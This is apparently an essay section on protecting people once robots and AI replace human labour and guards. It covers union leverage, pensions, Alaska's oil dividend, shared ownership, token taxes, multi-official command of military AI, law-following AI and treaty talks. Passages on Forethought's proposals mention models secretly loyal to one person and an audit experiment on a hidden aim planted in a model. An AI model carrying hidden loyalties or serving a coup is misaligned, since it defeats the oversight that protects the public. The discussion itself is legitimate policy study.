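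If robots do the guarding, technicians may matter most. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The engineers took some risk with their careers for people they would never meet, and they had leverage because they were hard to replace. But the promise depended on that leverage. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after protests over a contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped the pledge on weapons.

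People without jobs have no work to withhold, though they can still organise and vote. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes letting unions run unemployment benefits, retraining and job search for anyone who chooses them over the state's scheme. Only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and the plan would keep unions in touch with people who lose their jobs. Such a link can affect union membership. Sweden's unemployment funds have close ties to unions, and when the government sharply raised the funds' fees in 2007, the share of employees in unions fell from 77 to 71 per cent in two years. The plan would make unions larger, but if most of the new members were out of work, union strikes would not stop much work.

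### What employers say

Employers' most common objection is competition. An industry analyst told the Miami Herald that a carmaker who doesn't automate is "giving up a competitive advantage to someone else", above all to Chinese companies. Labour costs are part of this concern. General Motors estimated that its 2023 contract with the UAW would add about $500 to the labour cost of each vehicle (Miami Herald, 2026). That is only 1 per cent of the price of a $50,000 car, but it could be a large part of the profit on a cheap one.

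Sectoral bargaining covers a whole industry with one agreement. Its main attraction is that no company loses ground to its competitors, because all of them have to accept the same terms. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* recommends it because high union membership has not always been enough, and the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* adds boards that set standards for an industry. Neither the agreements nor the boards would bind a factory in another country, which is the Korean union's difficulty with Hyundai's plant in Georgia.

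Ports can lose cargo to other ports, even though they cannot move abroad. The Pacific Maritime Association (2019) told the Port of Los Angeles that technology lets ports grow to everyone's benefit. Air Freight News (2023) argues that the western ports prospered after 1960 because their union accepted machines while eastern dockworkers resisted. It also credits the growth of trade with Asia, much of which would have gone to the West Coast anyway. Full automation may be worth less than employers suggest. The consultancy McKinsey reported in 2018 that automated ports had cut their operating costs by 15 to 35 per cent but become 7 to 15 per cent less productive.

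Delay is a fair objection, though easy to overstate. If a machine would save 100,000 a year for ten years, waiting six months costs 50,000, or 5 per cent of the total. The share lost is larger if the machine will be out of date in two years, as much software is. But the delay saves money if the staff point out in the meantime that the machine doesn't work.

### Which gains outlast the leverage

Gains that people win while they are needed help them later only if they can keep those gains once they are no longer needed. Dockworkers who retired under the 1966 contract could collect $13,000 each, which no employer could take back once it was paid. The pay guarantee lasted only as long as its contract. Rights to notice and negotiation, like those of UNITE HERE, are useful while members can still threaten a strike, but without that threat they give people only early warning of being replaced.

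Suppose a union expects to keep its leverage for five more years and can win either a raise of 20 a day for those years or a pension of 10 a day for the thirty years after them. Ignoring interest, the pension is worth three times as much if the employer pays it, so the union should choose the pension if it thinks the chance of payment is better than one in three.

Promises that workers win while they are needed are more likely to be kept later if the money has already been set aside. The United Auto Workers bargained for pensions at the carmaker Studebaker when its main American plant could not run without the union's members. When Studebaker closed the plant in December 1963, the pension fund did not have enough money to pay everything the company had promised. Retired workers got their full pensions, but about 4,000 men in their forties and fifties got roughly 15 per cent of what they had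 earned, and younger workers got nothing. Congress set up federal pension insurance in 1974, partly because of this case.

Money already in a trust is safer than a promise to pay, and so are shares in the company that owns the robots, as long as a court will protect them and somebody will carry out the court's orders.

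## Shared ownership and legal limits on robot force

Workers who let an employer automate in return for a share of the proceeds have to keep their side of the bargain first. Suppose robots would earn an employer an extra 50 a day, but the workers can block them with a strike that costs him 40 a day. He offers the workers 20 a day permanently if they let the robots in. As long as a strike would cost him 40, he would lose by breaking his promise, because that saves him only 20. Once the robots are running, a strike costs him nothing, so he gains 20 a day by breaking it.

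The workers can see this in advance, so they may fight the robots even though the deal would have left both sides better off. Even an honest owner may meet this resistance if the workers can't tell him from a dishonest one. This is the same commitment problem as in the earlier example of the new plant, except that now the owner, rather than the workers, can't make a believable promise. Owners therefore have a selfish reason to look for promises they cannot break.

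Once an owner no longer needs people to work for him or protect him, whether he keeps a promise depends on who could stop him from breaking it and would want to. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites made their promises credible by extending the vote. People could also own part of the machines, or the law could limit what anyone may order armed machines to do.

### A dividend that politicians could cut

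Alaska shares income from its oil with its residents. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, whose principal the state may invest but not spend. Since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83 per cent of voters opposed spending some of those earnings on government.

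Alaska, which has no income tax, ran large deficits after oil prices fell sharply in 2014. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, cutting each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. One current and two former state senators sued, because a statute set a formula for the payment. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the statute could not guarantee the money. The legislature has to approve the dividend every year, like other spending, and the governor can veto it.

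Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but the legislature did not go back to the formula. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, while the formula would have given about $3,800. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which bought more than three times as much then.

The fund was worth over $80 billion by then. Politicians could not spend its principal without another constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of both chambers and a popular vote, but they could cut the dividend with an ordinary budget. The money saved helped pay for Alaskans' public services. Still, the state cut a very popular payment even though its residents could vote and it needed their work. A government that needed its people less would presumably find such a cut easier.

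### Owning a share

Alaskans cannot sell their claim to the dividend, and they lose it if they move away. They receive income from the fund but do not own a share of it. Another Alaskan settlement gave people ownership.

Oil companies found a huge field at Prudhoe Bay in 1968 but could not safely build a pipeline while Alaska Natives had unsettled claims to land along the route. In 1971 Congress settled the claims by transferring about 44 million acres and nearly a billion dollars to corporations that Alaska Natives would own. Most people who enrolled received 100 shares. They elect the directors, and they cannot sell their shares unless the shareholders vote to allow it. The corporations still have the land, even though the pipeline opened in 1977 and the claims could no longer delay it. Some of the corporations nearly failed, and Alaska Natives had to give up their claims to the rest of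 the state.

Legal title protects owners only if someone enforces it. An 1868 treaty reserved the Black Hills of Dakota for the Lakota, but the United States took the hills in 1877, after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of money for the hills but did not return them.

Governments can also give each person a small stake of their own. From 2005 the British government paid at least £250 into an account for every new baby, and the child could use the money at 18. A new government ended the scheme for children born from January 2011. This was politically much easier than taking back money already deposited, and about six million children kept their accounts.

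Such stakes are far too small to live on. A 2025 American law gives each child born between 2025 and 2028 an account with $1,000 invested in shares. At a return of 5 per cent a year after inflation, that would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years. Someone who spends 4 per cent of their savings each year would need $500,000, about 200 times as much, to have $20,000 a year.

Larger stakes would tempt people to sell. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and ownership soon passed to managers and a small group of businessmen. The Alaska Native corporations avoided this by restricting share sales, but this means shareholders who urgently need money can't sell their shares to raise it.

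Owning shares does not necessarily give people control either. When people hold shares through an index fund, the fund's manager usually casts the votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta but has around 60 per cent of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. If the public bought all the remaining shares, it would receive most of the profits, but he could still outvote it. In a company that runs guard robots, votes matter more than dividends because they determine who commands the robots.

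### Taxing the machines' work

A government without shares in AI companies can tax them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, which AI companies commonly bill for. With a 10 per cent tax, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to final consumers, so a business that bought AI to provide a service to another business would not pay it.

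An AI company would pay the tax directly to the government, but the cloud companies that run the models would calculate and report how much it owed. They would first try to check the AI company's token count from outside. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, they would audit the company with access to its system. The money would go to the country where people use the AI, so countries without AI companies would get some of it. Those countries often miss out on ordinary profit taxes because international companies can record their profits wherever taxes are low.

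Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early. They fear that a state living on AI revenue would neglect its people, as some oil states do, and would then have no reason to pass such a law. This seems only partly right, because a ruler who no longer needed people would still want money. He would probably keep the tax, and the greater risk is that he would stop sharing the revenue. An early law would therefore do more good if it paid the revenue into accounts that people owned than if it let each year's government decide how to spend it.

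The tax might also raise little when people most needed it. An owner whose robots run on his own computers and make things for his own use sells nothing the tax could apply to. Irwin and colleagues list models that companies run on their own machines as a problem still to solve, and they limit the proposal to an economy where people are still the main consumers. Revenue would also fall if token prices dropped faster than use grew. If the price fell by 90 per cent and use grew fivefold, the government would collect half as much.

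### Who may give the order

Shares, accounts and taxes all need someone to enforce them, so the rules for armed machines matter more than the rules for dividing the money.

Forethought recommends that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials or require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. The limit on each person's command would have to be low, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

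Suppose five officials share command of a robot force. Each would approve an unlawful order one time in five. Each would approve any lawful order, but in an emergency each has a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable.

| Approvals needed | Chance an unlawful order passes | Chance a lawful order passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | nearly 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 99.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 77% |

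Requiring three of the five officials to approve removes most of the danger and almost never blocks the country's defence, while requiring all five would often block it. These figures depend on the officials deciding independently. If a president can dismiss all five and appoint friends, requiring five approvals gives little more protection than requiring one.

The machines must also not be secretly loyal to anyone. Forethought suggests buying military AI from several independent companies, dividing the work of building each system between teams, and having outsiders audit it for such loyalties. It cites an experiment in which auditors looked for an aim that researchers had hidden in a model. Teams that could see the training data found the aim, but a team that could only question the model did not. Forethought also warns that using several suppliers would add little safety if they had all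 built their systems with the same company's AI.

A leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought accepts this but thinks some would hold, because a government cannot rewrite a company's terms of service on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Forethought is also hopeful because it thinks many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy chance. That is plausible for opportunists, but less reassuring about a determined president, who could threaten the company with prosecution until it changed its terms.

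### Machines that refuse

If soldiers' refusals protected people in the past, engineers could try to build machines that refuse too. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in government and other high-stakes roles should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. They call agents without that limit "AI henchmen", which would obey the law only when getting caught might hurt their boss. Human officials also have to fear prison or lawsuits themselves, and some refuse orders they think are wrong.

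Their example of a prison shows how people could lose legal protection if AI replaced officials. A prisoner needs daily medicine to keep his sight. The warden, angry at him, forges a doctor's note to stop it, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. Under American law he can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue it, because it is not a person. The medical staff would not be liable, because the forged note had deceived them, and some states are immune from such suits, so he would get no compensation.

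For this reason O'Keefe and colleagues want the government to test agents before using them, rather than rely on punishment afterwards, and to reject any that do not follow the law reliably enough. They are much less certain about what to require of private owners, partly because strict licensing could restrict personal liberty and slow innovation.

It is also uncertain whether engineers can build such a system. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that research on controlling AI undermines the assumption that developers can make obedience to law last. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for people may miss actions that are harmless when one person does them but harmful when many fast machines do. Many laws also depend on what a person intended, a test that is hard to apply to a machine. The idea is still at the research stage. The Institute for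 Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports discussions among more than forty scholars but does not claim that they agreed.

A ruler who controls the legislature can change the law that the machines follow. A machine that followed only the law would carry out legal but monstrous orders, which human soldiers sometimes refuse.

### Keeping people who can say no

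Governments could also reserve some jobs for people. Forethought tentatively suggests forbidding fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. These weapons could still fight foreign invaders or hostile AI systems at home, but only human soldiers could put down a rebellion.

An obvious objection is that human soldiers have often obeyed terrible orders. Christopher Browning described one case in *Ordinary Men* (1992). In July 1942, at Józefów in occupied Poland, a German police commander told about 500 men to shoot the village's Jewish women, children and old people. He said older men who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did, and more dropped out during the day, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people.

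A machine that followed the law against murder would have acted far better than those policemen, while one that simply obeyed orders would have been at least as bad. People differ, so some may refuse an order even when most obey. A thousand robots running the same software will probably all make the same choice, so the quality of that software matters more, for better or worse, than the character of human soldiers.

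Robots may also save lives. They can replace soldiers in dangerous places, as in Ukraine, and they can hold their fire until someone else shoots, because losing a robot costs only money. A rule about who may order robots to fire would keep most of these benefits, since robots could still carry supplies, bring out the wounded and watch a border.

Competition is a more serious difficulty. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that if foreign rivals adopt AI agents, the American government may feel it has to do the same. This is a good argument against giving up military robots altogether, but it does little to justify allowing their use against a country's own citizens, since the ability to fire on protesters does not deter invaders.

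Keeping people in these jobs would protect the public only if there were enough of them. China's government replaced General Xu and found other troops. A ruler could also replace a few officers who had a veto over the robots, especially if the robots would work without them.

### What a treaty would leave out

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Many countries support limits, and 163 voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October 2026, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Shortly before the vote, a Peruvian diplomat proposed that countries start negotiating and finish a draft protocol by 2028.

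The convention's review conference in November did not go that far. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia said existing law was enough. The conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to write a text. The member states will then decide whether it should be binding.

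Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called this a significant step forward. As the conference was ending, the International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026). Campaigners count 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Those states could write a treaty elsewhere without the countries that object, as others did for landmines in 1997, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

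Even a binding protocol would probably not cover robot police or private guards, because the convention deals with armed conflict. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars but expressly left out riots and other internal disturbances. Other arms treaties have the same gap. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it on crowds.

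In domestic policing, the limits on robot force are mostly local. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. The protests worked because the supervisors needed votes and the city had few robots.

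Private owners have even fewer special rules to follow. Forethought's rules on command are about armies, and O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to government. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots, but a company can withdraw such a promise, as Google did with its pledge on weapons. A law covering robot makers might work better than one covering every owner, since there are fewer makers to inspect. Someone would still have to enforce it against an owner who already had the robots.

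### Owners who check each other

That enforcer could be someone whose work the owner doesn't need. Several separate holders of armed machines might restrain one another. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin worked out how this could happen in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008).

If three owners had 10,000, 11,000 and 12,000 guard robots and were subject to no law, any two could rob the third. But the stronger of the two could then rob the weaker, so the weaker would refuse to join. Because this is true of every pair, all three would keep what they have, even though none needs the others' work.

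If a fourth owner with 13,000 joined, any three of the four could rob the one left out and then stop, because those three would be in balance again. Adding an owner therefore does not always make the group safer, and being the strongest does not protect the fourth. The reasoning also assumes that the owners know each other's strength and that the larger force always wins. A secret advance in weapons would upset the balance.

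This balance does not protect people without robots. Robbing them makes no owner weaker, so no owner has to fear the consequences. In 1215 England's barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta, which gave 25 barons the right to seize his castles if he broke it. Most of its protections were for free men, and much of the population was unfree. The pope annulled it within three months and civil war followed, though later kings reissued it.

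A balance of power among those who control the robots would protect ordinary people only if some of them answered to the public. A country could divide its robots between a national army, regional forces under elected governors and city police, each with its own suppliers. A public fund could hold voting shares in the companies that make the robots. If a president then asked a governor to help cancel an election, the governor would have a reason to refuse, because the president might turn on him next. That reason would remain even if nobody's labour mattered any more. But the country would have to divide the forces before anyone had enough robots to overpower the rest.

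Divided forces can also be used against the people they should protect. In 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard away from him and sent in the army so the students could attend.
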